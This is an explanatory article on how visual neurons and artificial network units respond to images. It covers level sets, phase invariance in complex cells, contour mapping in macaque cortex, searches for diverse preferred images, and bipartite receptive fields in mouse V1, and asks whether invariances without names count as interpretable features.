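# Whether invariances that cannot be put into words count as interpretable features, and how to judge explanations of what a unit responds to

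## Units, tuning and invariance

Very different images can produce the same response in a neuron in the visual system or a unit in an artificial neural network. An *invariance* is a change to the image that leaves the response the same, or nearly so. Some invariances are easy to describe. For example, a neuron may respond equally well to a round object whether it is red or green. Experimenters can display and measure other invariances that nobody has an ordinary phrase for. This matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain in understandable terms what the parts of a network respond to, and usually does so in words. Researchers disagree about whether an invariance without a description can belong to an interpretable feature.

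### Units and selectivity

A *unit* is a biological neuron, a recording site, or an element of an artificial network whose response to an image is a single number. For a neuron, this number is usually the firing rate, the count of electrical pulses per second in a short window after the image appears. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, average the rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears. Some of their recording sites pick up a cluster of neighbouring cells, which then counts as one unit. An artificial network is a program made of layers of simple elements whose connection strengths come from training, and the response of each element is called its activation.

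Most of the biological recordings come from three areas of the monkey brain. Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and its neurons respond to small local patterns such as an edge at a certain angle. V4 comes later in the pathway. *Linear and non-linear properties of feature selectivity in V4 neurons* (Touryan and Mazer, 2015) describes V4 tuning as intermediate in complexity between that of V1 and inferotemporal cortex, which comes later still. Neurons towards the back of inferotemporal cortex respond to fairly simple features, while those towards the front respond to complex shapes, faces and hands.

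A unit is *selective* to the extent that it responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. One common measure appears in Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, who showed each neuron 213 pictures, mostly of single objects. With Rᵢ for the response to picture i and n for the number of pictures, the measure is

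S = [1 − (ΣRᵢ/n)² / (ΣRᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n).

A neuron that responds equally to every picture scores 0. For a neuron that responds to only one picture, the fraction in the middle is 1/n and the score is 1.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports that many neurons in V1 and V4 fire at a raised baseline, go above it for one kind of feature and drop below it for another. The traditional account of a neuron as a feature detector, nearly silent until something close to its *preferred image* appears, is therefore incomplete. The preferred image is the one found or synthesised to drive a neuron as strongly as possible, so for these neurons it marks only the top of their firing range.

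### The tuning function and its level sets

The *tuning function* f gives a unit's response f(I) to every image I, including all the images that no one has ever shown it. Wang and Ponce picture it as a landscape, with images as locations and the response as height, so that the preferred image sits on a summit. The *level set* for a response c is

{I : f(I) = c},

that is, all the images to which the unit responds with exactly c. On a map of the landscape it would be a contour line. For a real neuron f is something of an idealisation, since the same image evokes a slightly different response each time, and experimenters therefore average over presentations and smooth the result before they draw any contours.

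Neuroscientists used level sets, which they call iso-response curves, long before they applied them to photographs. In *The iso-response method*, Gollisch and Herz (2012) explain that these curves can reveal how a neuron combines its inputs. Suppose two neurons each receive inputs s₁ and s₂, and one neuron's firing depends on the sum s₁ + s₂ while the other's depends on the sum of squares s₁² + s₂². Raising a single input and plotting the response may not tell them apart, because each neuron also has an output stage, with a threshold and a ceiling, that can make the two plots identical. Finding the pairs of inputs that produce the same response does tell them apart. Starting from (5, 0), the summing neuron gives the same response to (3, 2), and its iso-response curve is a straight line. The squaring neuron gives the same response to (3, 4), since 9 + 16 = 25, and its curve is a circle. The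 output stage treats all points on one curve alike, so it doesn't affect the curve's shape. The shape shows how the neuron combines its inputs, and in that sense, Gollisch and Herz write, the curves represent the neuron's invariances.

### Two senses of invariance

In the older sense, an invariance is tolerance of a change that the experimenter specifies beforehand, usually one that preserves the object's identity, such as a shift in position, a change in size or a rotation. Ito, Tamura and colleagues (1995), in *Size and position invariance of neuronal responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, found that 21% of the cells they studied responded over a size range of more than four octaves (four octaves is a factor of sixteen), while another 43% responded over less than two. Neurons do not show complete invariance of this kind. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) point out that inferotemporal neurons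 respond only within a limited part of the visual field, and that the response often weakens as the stimulus moves away from the centre of that part. Many researchers therefore say "tolerance", which can vary in degree, and *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* gives this reason for using the term.

Even with an agreed list of changes, there are two ways to measure tolerance, and they can give different results. Zoccolan and colleagues distinguish *absolute* tolerance, where the response itself is preserved under the change, from *relative* tolerance, where only the ranking of objects is preserved. Suppose a neuron fires at 40, 20 and 10 pulses per second to a face, a car and a shoe, and at 20, 10 and 5 when all three pictures shrink. Its relative tolerance is perfect, though every response has halved. Using the absolute measure, Zoccolan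 and colleagues found that highly selective neurons were typically less tolerant. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (2016) reports that selective neurons were more tolerant by the relative measure.

Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, also scored neurons' preferences among objects. They recorded 127 neurons, matched the total change in pixels across four transformations, and correlated each neuron's responses to ten objects before and after each transformation. For the larger changes, 42% of neurons kept a significant correlation across size and position, compared with 28% across rotation in the plane and rotation in depth. These results are useful for understanding object recognition, but a neuron's responses before and after a transformation can correlate strongly even if its response to every object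 changes.

In the general sense, which Wang and Ponce adopt, an invariance is any movement within a level set, meaning any change to the image that keeps the response f(I) at c. The change counts whether or not anyone had listed it in advance and whether or not the object is still the same object. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, argue for starting from the response on practical grounds, because an experiment that tests known transformations cannot reveal one that nobody thought of. The general sense is also stricter than relative tolerance, because the response itself has to stay the same. It is local too, since a change of colour that doesn't affect the response to one image may well alter the response to another.

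### A complex cell, worked through

The textbook example of an invariance with a name comes from V1, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished simple cells from complex cells about sixty years ago. The difference shows up clearly with gratings, which are patterns of regular light and dark stripes. The *phase* of a grating, φ, is the position of its stripes within one cycle, from 0° to 360°. Sliding the stripes sideways changes only the phase.

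A simple cell behaves roughly like a filter followed by a threshold. The filter is a template, usually a few stripes that fade out towards the edges (a Gabor filter). Its output is the sum of the products of the image and the template at each point. For a grating with the same angle and stripe width as the template, the output is large when the light stripes of the two line up, and it drops to zero when the grating shifts by a quarter of a cycle from there. A complex cell responds to such a grating wherever its stripes fall.

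The standard account of this is the energy model, which Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, set out for moving patterns. It uses two filters, identical except that their stripes are a quarter-cycle (90°) apart, squares the two outputs and adds them. For a matching grating of amplitude 3, in units where a filter's greatest output equals the amplitude, the outputs are 3 cos φ and 3 sin φ, and the response is

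(3 cos φ)² + (3 sin φ)² = 9 (cos² φ + sin² φ) = 9.

| Phase φ | 3 cos φ | 3 sin φ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| 30° | 2.598 | 1.5 | 6.75 + 2.25 = 9 |
| 90° | 0 | 3 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

A simple cell with only the cosine filter would output 3, 2.6 and 0 for the same three gratings. The complex cell's level set for c = 9 is a circle of radius 3 in the plane of the two filter outputs, and sliding the grating moves the point around this circle. Raising the amplitude to 4 gives 16 at every phase, which is a different level set. So the model cell is invariant to phase but still sensitive to contrast. The invariance can also be described in a few words, since someone told to "slide the stripes sideways" can produce the images.

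Even here, though, phase is a small part of the level set. A greyscale patch of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. Requiring a response of 9 imposes one equation on them, which leaves 9,999 dimensions along which the patch can vary (ignoring limits on how dark or bright a pixel can be). One of these is phase, and the other 9,998 correspond to adding patterns for which both filters give zero, such as texture much finer than the stripes of the templates.

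Real complex cells follow the formula only approximately. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools several simple cells with different phases, and if the pooled cells are slightly uneven, the response fluctuates as the grating slides. In the simulated version that Cadena and colleagues examine, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase. The definition of invariance includes "or nearly so" because of such variation. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* (2013) likewise treats the two-filter formula as probably a compact description of a much larger pool of filters.

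A complex cell responds almost equally to every phase, but one phase is very slightly the best. Cadena and colleagues also point out that a search for the cell's preferred image therefore ends on a single striped patch, as it does for a simple cell. The two images look the same, so they don't show that the cells differ in their sensitivity to phase.

### Generators, digital twins and features

Arbitrary changes to pixels mostly produce visual static, so experimenters who want to explore level sets among natural-looking pictures use an *image generator*, a network that turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into an image. Small changes to the code produce small, smooth changes in the picture. Wang and Ponce use a generator whose code has 4,096 numbers. A level set within its images normally has 4,095 dimensions, one fewer than the code, although at a summit it can shrink to a point. To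 find a summit, they show a batch of images, record the neuron's responses, alter the codes in the direction that raised the firing rate, and repeat. They then sample images on a two-dimensional surface around the summit, where level sets are curves that can be drawn. Along one of these curves, the image changed by a rotation of hue, but the changes along many others were hard to summarize simply.

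Recording time is the main limit on this work. Researchers can get round it by running experiments on a *digital twin*, a network trained to predict a recorded neuron's responses. Karantzas and colleagues showed monkeys between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session and trained such networks on the responses. They kept a twin if its predictions for images held back from training had a correlation above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. In V1, 443 of 453 neurons passed (98%), and in V4, 205 of 394 (52%). They could then use the twins to compute responses to 1.2 million images. But an invariance found in a twin is a prediction about the neuron, and the pass rates suggest more caution about such predictions in V4 than in V1.

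Some units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers on artificial networks call these units *polysemantic*, and neuroscientists call the property mixed selectivity. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, give the example of a unit that fires for both cars and cats. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in its *activation space*, the space with one axis per unit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that units can be polysemantic even when feature directions don't overlap. For example, if "cat" and "car" have perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the axes of two units, activating either feature changes the activity of both units.

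If the meaningful things are directions, one can train a small network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to find them. It converts each pattern of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original pattern from the few directions whose numbers are not zero. Each direction the SAE learns is called an *SAE feature*. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) extracts such features from a vision model. The strength of an SAE feature on a given image is a single number, so the feature has a tuning function and level sets, just as a neuron does.

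### Existing, recognisable and nameable invariances

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a car drive a polysemantic unit equally hard, they belong to the same level set. Two phases of the same grating also share a level set for a complex cell. We therefore cannot infer from two images sharing a level set whether a person would find anything in common between them.

Whether the invariance exists depends only on f, not on whether anyone understands the change to the image. One can test for it by changing the image and checking whether the response stays the same to within the noise.

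An invariance is *recognisable* if people who have seen examples can sort new cases correctly, even if they can't say how. Most of us can recognise a friend's handwriting but would struggle to describe it. Klindt and colleagues define a feature by what people can discern, and in the experiments they rely on, participants choose between images without using words.

An invariance is *nameable* if a few ordinary words are enough to tell another person what is meant. A *verbal explanation*, a phrase or short text in ordinary language that describes what a unit responds to, can convey only the invariances that words can describe. A fluent phrase can also be wrong, because the change it describes may in fact alter the unit's response, so naming an invariance does not show that it exists. Even an accurate description does not show that the network uses what is described, as Shi and colleagues point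 out for features in general. The complex cell's invariance to the phase of a grating exists, is used and can be named, which makes the cell a good first example but a poor guide to how often the three coincide.

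## What lies on the level sets of visual neurons

Wang and Ponce recorded from sites in V1, V4 and the posterior part of inferotemporal cortex in two macaque monkeys. They traced contours of equal response for these sites and looked at how the image changed along them. They suggested that the transformations people can name, such as rotation, may be a small fraction of those to which a neuron is invariant. How well the recordings support this depends a good deal on how they chose the images and judged the contours.

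### Tuning curves as slices of a landscape

According to the code repository *Tuning Manifold Level Sets*, the recordings are the same ones Wang and Ponce (2022) used to develop the idea of a tuning landscape in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*. (The ventral stream is the pathway from V1 through V4 to inferotemporal cortex.) Neuroscientists usually describe a visual neuron with a tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against a single variable, such as the angle of a grating. Wang and Ponce treat every such curve as a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. In a dissertation with a longer account of the experiment, *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) adds that none of these variables is the only right one, and that nobody has an estimate of how many others the cortex might encode.

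One can avoid choosing a variable by starting from the image that evokes the neuron's maximum response. Every pixel has a darkest and a brightest value, so the set of possible images is bounded, and a continuous function on such a set must reach a maximum. On this account, the neuron's firing rate reflects how close an image is to this preferred image, or to one of several. Wang compares this with place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is near a certain spot, largely regardless of the direction it came from. If visual neurons work similarly, two images that differ from the preferred image by the same amount will evoke about the same response, even if one differs in colour and the other in some way that has no name.

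### Finding a summit and sampling around it

Each session began with 30 texture-like synthetic images and ten reference pictures. The monkey kept its eyes on a small circle while the images appeared one at a time, for 100 milliseconds each, in the part of the visual field where the chosen site responded. An evolutionary algorithm then used the firing rates to compute 40 new latent codes for the next round. Each round took between half a minute and a minute, and the firing rate usually stopped rising after about half an hour.

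The search raised the firing rate significantly in 79% of 91 sessions. On average, the best image sampled around each resulting peak drove its site at 229 spikes per second, compared with 145 for the best comparison photograph. The contours near a peak therefore often lie at response levels that ordinary photographs do not reach.

To map the surroundings, the experimenters needed a surface small enough to cover in one session. The codes from successive rounds trace a path through the 4,096-dimensional latent space, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which this path varies most. The first direction, v₁, reproduces the preferred image once it has the right length. The next two, v₂ and v₃, complete a hemisphere of codes,

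z(θ, φ) = R (cos θ cos φ · v₁ + sin θ cos φ · v₂ + sin φ · v₃),

where R is the length of the final codes in the search. At θ = φ = 0 the formula gives the preferred image. In this generator, lengthening a code mostly raises the contrast of the image, so keeping R constant keeps contrast out of the comparison. Both angles ran from −90° to 90° in steps of 18°, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 grid points. When φ is 90°, however, the formula gives R·v₃ whatever the value of θ, so eleven grid points share one image. The same happens at −90°, which leaves 101 different images to show to the monkey.

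Most of the maps looked like a smooth hill. A bell-shaped function adapted to the sphere explained a median of 72% of the variance in the maps; noise would have limited a perfect model to about 88%. If the hill is round, the fitted response above its floor falls off as exp[κ(cos α − 1)], where α is the angle from the summit and a larger κ means a narrower hill. The mean κ rose from V1 to inferotemporal cortex. The third column of the table gives the distance from the summit at which the response falls to 80% of its peak, calculated from this formula.

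| Area | Mean κ | Angle at which the response falls to 80% | Rise in firing with a 50-dimensional search, relative to the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (at the border with V2) | 0.72 | 46° | 101% |
| V4 | 1.82 | 29° | 84% |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 3.19 | 22° | 71% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment on how many features a neuron is tuned to. The experimenters ran two searches in parallel for each site, one in the full latent space and one in a random 50-dimensional part of it. The restricted search did as well as the full one in V1, but in inferotemporal cortex it achieved only 71% of the full search's increase in firing. Wang simulated both searches with a model neuron whose response depended on some dimensions of the code and barely changed along the others. The two searches performed alike with ten tuned dimensions, and the gap between them grew as more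 were added. The recordings therefore suggest that neurons in inferotemporal cortex are tuned to more dimensions than neurons in V1, although the simulation left out neural noise and does not give a number of dimensions for either area.

### From responses to contours

Drawing contours requires a response at every point of the hemisphere, but the experiment measured responses at only 101 points. Wang and Ponce therefore fitted a smooth surface through the average responses, matching the amount of smoothing to the measured noise so that the surface would not follow random bumps. On each of 90 maps, they traced contours at 21 evenly spaced levels between the lowest and highest response. They then used the generator to produce images at equal intervals along a contour, giving a strip of pictures that the site should respond to equally.

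On a hemisphere, a contour is either a closed loop or a line that runs off the edge. According to Morse theory, which relates the shape of a landscape to its peaks and passes, if the number of loops changes between two levels, there must be a summit, a hollow or a pass at a height between them, unless a contour has reached the edge of the map. Suppose a map has two summits, with heights of 100 and 70, and the pass between them is at 50. At level 80 there is one loop, around the higher summit. At level 60 there are two, and at level 40 a single loop surrounds both summits.

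For each map, Wang and Ponce worked down from the maximum and recorded the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop. This level fell from V1 through V4 to inferotemporal cortex, with a rank correlation of −0.565 between the level and the area's place in the sequence. Maps from inferotemporal cortex more often had one sharp, isolated peak, surrounded by single loops down to low levels. More of the V1 maps had several peaks at high levels, and their contours broke up near the maximum.

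Noise could explain part of this difference, since random variation breaks up contours and the V1 maps were the least reliable of the three. But artificial units have no such noise, and the same analysis of a trained network showed nearly the same trend, with a correlation of −0.589 between the level and layer depth.

Closed loops are common around the peaks because any smooth, isolated peak has them. Wang and Ponce accordingly conclude that it is fairly easy to construct an image transformation to which a neuron is invariant, by moving off a peak and circling it at a constant level of response. Finding such an invariance is therefore unsurprising, and the interesting part is how the image changes along the loop.

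### The geometry of level sets in an artificial network

A two-dimensional map covers very little of a 4,096-dimensional space. To explore the rest, Wang and Ponce used a ResNet50, a 50-layer image-classification network. It had been adversarially trained, meaning that its training images included small alterations designed to cause mistakes. They chose it because it ranked high at the time on Brain-Score, a leaderboard that compares networks with brain recordings.

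For each unit they first found a preferred image I\*, and then looked for other codes z that minimise

|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I\*),

where G is the generator and D is a measure of how different two images look, based on networks fitted to human judgements of similarity. The first term keeps the response near the chosen level c. The second makes the search favour images close to the preferred one when β is 5, and images far from it when β is −5. Before measuring distances they masked the images, so that changes outside the region to which the unit responds would count for little. Some searches started from the summit and others from random codes. With six layers, 60 units per layer, 11 response levels, five kinds of search and 40 repetitions, this came to 792,000 optimisation runs.

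The ratio of the largest to the smallest image distance describes the shape of the level set around a summit. Take the hill

f(x, y) = 100 − 25x² − y²

and the level c = 75. Along the x-axis one reaches this level after moving a distance of 1, and along the y-axis after moving 5, so the contour is an ellipse and the ratio is 5. On a perfectly round hill it would be 1. A high ratio means that the image can change a lot in some directions, and only a little in others, before the response drops by the same amount.

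Units in the middle layers had high ratios. In the penultimate layer the ratio averaged only 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so the farthest images found on a level set were not much farther from the preferred image than the nearest. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because a search that stops too early underestimates the largest distance and overestimates the smallest. If the measured ratios are accurate, the level set near a unit's peak response in the penultimate layer is roughly a shell around the preferred image. The images on it all differ from the preferred image by a similar amount, but they may differ from it in different ways.

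Near a round peak in a unit's response, there are no flat directions, and the response stays constant only because the image stays at the same overall distance from the preferred one. The complex cell's invariance to phase is quite different, because sliding a grating's stripes moves the image along a level ridge. Middle-layer units have long flat directions that are closer to such ridges.

Wang and Ponce also compared the most distant images they could reach from the summit with the most distant they could reach from random starting points. In every layer the random starts led further away, by average factors of 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and by more in the higher ones. They infer that the level sets consist of separate pieces around separate summits, and that these are more isolated in the higher layers. This assumes that a search can reach every part of a connected piece, since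 a search that got stuck would also produce a factor above 1. If the summits are separate, a description of the images around one of them will leave out the others. Polysemantic units should have such landscapes, but we cannot tell from the distances alone whether a person would find the images around two summits unrelated.

### The hue circle

The clearest contour came from a site in one monkey's posterior inferotemporal cortex, where the search had ended on a red-pink round object. At 80% of the maximum response, the contour was a closed loop around this image. The pictures along it formed an almost perfect circle of hues, while the object kept roughly the same spherical shape. Wang and Ponce could therefore describe the transformation in a short phrase, as rotating the object's hue.

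The site's invariance to hue can also be described as the action of a group. Rotations of the hue circle can be combined and undone, and the site's response is the same after any of them. But this is true of every closed contour, since one can always rotate the images around the loop. The group structure therefore doesn't distinguish the hue circle from loops that nobody can describe. The difference is that people already had a name for the change around the hue circle.

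In the same session the monkey also saw photographs, and those that drove the site strongly included an orange, a green apple and a piece of brown toast, though none evoked as high a response as the preferred image. These responses suggest that the site's tolerance of colour isn't an artefact of the generator, but the test is loose because an orange and a piece of toast also differ in shape and texture. Showing one photograph in several colours would have isolated the effect of hue. Wang and Ponce reasonably conclude that the neuron was "relatively invariant" to the object's colour.

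Every image on the contour should evoke a response a fifth weaker than the red-pink object in the middle does, so the loop does not establish that one could recolour the preferred image without weakening the response. The responses along the contour are also equal partly because of the smoothing. For an inferotemporal site of average width, the 80% contour lies about 22° from the peak, and the eight nearest grid points lie at 18° or 25°, so the contour's course depends mainly on the responses to a handful of images.

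### Contours that resist description

For comparison, Wang and Ponce print strips of images from other contours, with examples from V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex. The layout is much like that of the hue circle, with the preferred image and a mask that highlights the region most closely related to the response. They do not describe the strips, and present them only as lacking a readily interpretable transformation. Some of the examples come from V1, which also supplies the textbook case of an invariance with a name, so the difficulty is evidently not confined to areas whose neurons respond to complex shapes.

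They write that "more often than not, there are no easy labels" for the transformations on a level set. They think this is because units learn whatever features are useful, so more of one feature can make up for less of another.

The statement rests on the authors' own inspection. They don't count how many contours they could describe, they set no criterion for an easy label, and they didn't ask anyone else to look. Independent raters could have moved the result in either direction. Someone used to describing textures might find words for a strip that two neuroscientists couldn't describe. It is also easy to call a strip "getting rounder" when several other things are changing too, and a second person given only that phrase might fail to pick out the right strip. "More often than not" is therefore an impression, though the examples do show that two people who knew the material well couldn't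 describe some of the contours.

Each contour also depends on the slice that the experimenters chose. They took the axes v₂ and v₃ from the path of the search, and had no reason to expect either axis to match a change that people have a word for. If we drew a complex cell's contour in a plane defined by two arbitrary patterns of pixels, going around it would take the phase through a full cycle, but everything else that distinguishes the two patterns would change too. An observer might well report an invariance with no name, even though the cell's invariance to phase is one of the most easily named in neuroscience. A contour that nobody can describe may therefore mix changes that could each be named. Another slice through the inferotemporal site might likewise have missed its circle of hues.

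In ten sessions with one monkey, the experimenters repeated the mapping on other slices, using the 49th and 50th principal components as axes, and again using two random directions. Wang reports that the maps were comparable. This is good evidence that the hill shape doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it doesn't show whether the images along the contours were any easier to describe. Wang also cautions that two-dimensional sections could miss directions in which the response is unusually stable or falls unusually fast.

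A slice leaves out more of a neuron's level set when the neuron is tuned to more dimensions. Wang and Ponce hypothesise that a neuron tuned to d dimensions has a sphere-like level set of d − 1 dimensions around its peak. When d = 2, the level set is a circle and one contour could show all of it, but when d = 20, it has 19 dimensions and a contour is only a one-dimensional curve within it. If inferotemporal neurons are tuned to more dimensions than V1 neurons, as the restricted searches suggest, a single contour is a poorer sample of their invariances.

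Many recording sites were also clusters of cells, and a cluster's contour need not be a contour for any of its cells. If one cell drops from 30 to 10 spikes per second along a path while its neighbour rises from 10 to 30, the total stays at 40 and the site appears invariant. Some of the puzzling strips could arise this way. Single cells did have narrower hills than the clusters recorded on the same electrodes.

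The generator may also make the images harder to describe, because it tends to produce textures and fragments, while many everyday words apply to whole objects. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) found that searches at the same sites with a texture-like and an object-like generator produced images that looked different overall but shared local motifs. A contour through object-like images might be easier to put into words.

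Most invariances probably still have no names, because a level set with thousands of dimensions allows far more transformations than any vocabulary covers. This was already true of the complex cell. But the fraction that can be named depends on which changes are counted. If every independent direction in the latent space counts, the fraction is tiny almost by definition, and many of those directions barely alter the picture. Counting only the changes a person would notice would be fairer, but the level-set study did not collect the data for that.

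## Searches that found invariances with short descriptions

An alternative to tracing contours on a chosen slice is to search for a set of images that all excite a unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. Researchers have run such searches on artificial networks and on digital twins, and in one case they showed the resulting images to living mice. Several of the searches found invariances that can be described in a sentence. All the searches stay near the top of the unit's response range, so they don't explore the level sets at lower responses.

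### Rewarding difference within a batch

Because a search for a single preferred image misses a complex cell's invariance to phase, Cadena and colleagues in 2018 searched for several images x₁, …, xₙ together, by maximising

Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards strong responses. P(x) is the probability of x under a model of natural images, so the second term discourages visual static. In the third term, d is the distance between the activations that two images produce in the network's previous layer. The minimum is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so this term rewards making those two less similar.

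Rewarding the average distance would not work as well. If a complex cell is shown two gratings at a phase of 0° and two at 180°, the average phase distance over the six pairs is 120°. The average is also 120° if the four gratings are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. But the smallest distance is 0° in the first case and 90° in the second, so only the minimum favours images that spread around the whole circle.

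The weight λ sets how much the search favors variety over a strong response. Cadena and colleagues tried a range of values and, for each unit in an artificial network, kept the largest λ at which the average response stayed above 90% of the maximum. They chose 90% after looking at the images, and the choice partly determines how invariant a unit appears to be.

They applied the method to VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to classify photographs. In a middle layer with 256 units, they could at least double the smallest distance between images, and for some units increase it a hundredfold, while keeping at least 90% of the response. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so the invariance comes from training and not just from the architecture.

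Two kinds of unit stood out, which Cadena and colleagues called texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, wherever the grid lines fell and whatever their angle. One shape detector responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its *receptive field*, the region of the image that affects its response. It tolerated changes in the circle's size and colour but was sensitive to the circle's position.

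They then devised a measure for each description. For textures, they synthesised an image twice the size of the receptive field, optimised so that crops from anywhere in it would excite the unit. If the crops excite the unit about as strongly as the original batch did, the unit tolerates shifts of its texture. For shapes, they averaged pairs of images from the batch, restored the contrast and measured the response again. Averaging two slightly deformed circles leaves something like a circle, but the same procedure destroys a grid if the two copies are shifted. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, although a complex cell would score high on both.

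The results did not carry over to ResNet-50, a network with comparable accuracy. The same searches found hardly any units in its early layers that tolerated shifts of a texture. Cadena and colleagues also searched a model of monkey V1 neurons and found only simple and complex cells. They concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances, but later searches have cast doubt on this.

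### From a digital twin to a living mouse

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) also tested their images on the neurons themselves. On the first day, an awake mouse saw 5,100 natural images for half a second each while a microscope recorded fluorescence signals from thousands of V1 neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained digital twins on the recordings and synthesised new images for selected neurons. On the second day, they found the same neurons again and showed the mouse the new images.

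Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after a correction for noise. For each selected neuron, the researchers started with 20 noisy copies of its preferred image and adjusted them to minimise

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r\*, 0) − λ min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ),

where rᵢ is the twin's response to image Iᵢ and r\* its response to the preferred image. The first term is zero for any image that reaches 85% of r\*. An image at 75% adds 0.10 to the sum, but one at 95% gains nothing over one at 85%, so the search can spend any surplus response on making the images more varied. The distance d is measured directly between pixels. Brightness and contrast were held constant, which prevents the search from simply producing lighter and darker versions of one picture.

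In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the preferred image, compared with the 85% that the twins predicted. In a smaller test with 20 presentations of each image, the researchers estimated that single images typically reached 64–73%. These are invariances only in a loose sense, since the response falls by about a quarter. Such responses are still unusual. The twins predicted that only 0.17% of 41 million patches from natural photographs would exceed 64%.

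Ding and colleagues tested whether the varied images excite the neurons simply because they resemble the preferred image. They changed the preferred image in random directions, keeping every result closer to it than any of the varied images were. The changed images evoked 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural patches that were similarly close evoked 63%. The neurons therefore tolerate some changes much better than others of the same size. This pattern is closer to the level ridge of a complex cell than to the round peaks that Wang and Ponce found in the penultimate layer of their network.

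The difference between the varied images reaches V1 despite the mouse's poor eyesight. A simple classifier that read the activity of the V1 population could identify which of two varied images the mouse had seen, with a median accuracy of 80% against 50% by chance. The experiment did not test whether the mouse could act on the difference.

### The two-part receptive field

Some neurons had 20 nearly identical images, like a simple cell, and a few had gratings in different phases, like a complex cell. For others, the images looked like different patches of a single texture. In many neurons, one part of the receptive field kept the same pattern in every image while the texture in the other part shifted. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*.

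They turned the observation into a formula for generating new images,

I = m_V · T + m_F · I\*,

where T is a synthesised sheet of texture and I\* is the preferred image. The masks m_V and m_F select the variable and the fixed part of the receptive field. To make a new image, one cuts a random crop of T to fit the variable part and copies the fixed part from I\*. They located the variable part by finding the pixels that differed most across the 20 original images. If m_V covers the whole receptive field, the formula describes a neuron that accepts any shift of its texture, which is the hypothesis Cadena and colleagues had tested on VGG-19.

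The table gives the average responses of neurons in living mice. The baseline changes from row to row, so the percentages are not all directly comparable.

| Images shown | Response | As a percentage of the response to |
|---|---|---|
| Texture crops over the whole receptive field | 31% | the varied images |
| Texture crops in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% | the varied images |
| Preferred image with the fixed part blanked out | 74% | the preferred image |
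| Preferred image with the variable part blanked out | 33% | the preferred image |
| Two-part images with natural patches in the fixed part | 55% | the two-part images |
| Two-part images with another neuron's texture | 74% | the two-part images |

The two-part formula reproduces most of the effect, and the single-texture formula clearly fails. The remaining rows show that the two parts contribute unequally, since a neuron keeps a third of its response without the texture but about three quarters without the fixed pattern. It is therefore too strong to say that the neuron "needs" the fixed pattern, though the blanking left some of the pattern visible and probably understated its importance.

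Ding and colleagues also tried two other formulas. One allowed both parts to shift, and the other spread a mixture of fixed pattern and shifting texture over the whole receptive field. Both produced images that were less effective and less like the original varied images. Eye movements did not explain the division. Electrode recordings gave similar results, so the division is unlikely to be an artefact of the microscope.

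The phrase "two-part receptive field" fits some V1 neurons much better than others. The researchers scored each neuron's degree of invariance by how well its response held up as the variable part grew. The median score was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for real neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. Many of the neurons tested in live mice came from the more invariant half of the population, although a random selection gave similar results.

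The degree of invariance can be useful even for neurons that have no good description. Ding and colleagues also computed how varied each neuron's images were, on a scale where 0 matches an ideal simple cell and 1 an ideal complex cell. They compared these scores with a map of the connections between neurons in one mouse. In connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored an average of 0.16 higher than the sending neuron, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. The difference between these averages is small and is based on 19 sending neurons, but it agrees with Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells gain invariance by pooling less invariant inputs.

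### The link to object boundaries

The two parts usually differ in *spatial frequency*, which is high for fine patterns and low for coarse ones. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, 77% had a finer pattern in the variable part and about 5% had a coarser one. A fine texture often appears beside a coarse pattern at the edge of an object, so Ding and colleagues asked whether the neurons respond especially well to such edges.

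The researchers used photographs of birds in which people had marked the outline of the bird. For each neuron, they used the twin to pick the 100 most effective of over a million crops. In these crops, the line between bird and background matched the division of the receptive field better than it did in random crops. The match was significantly better for 51% of neurons, while 5% showed the reverse.

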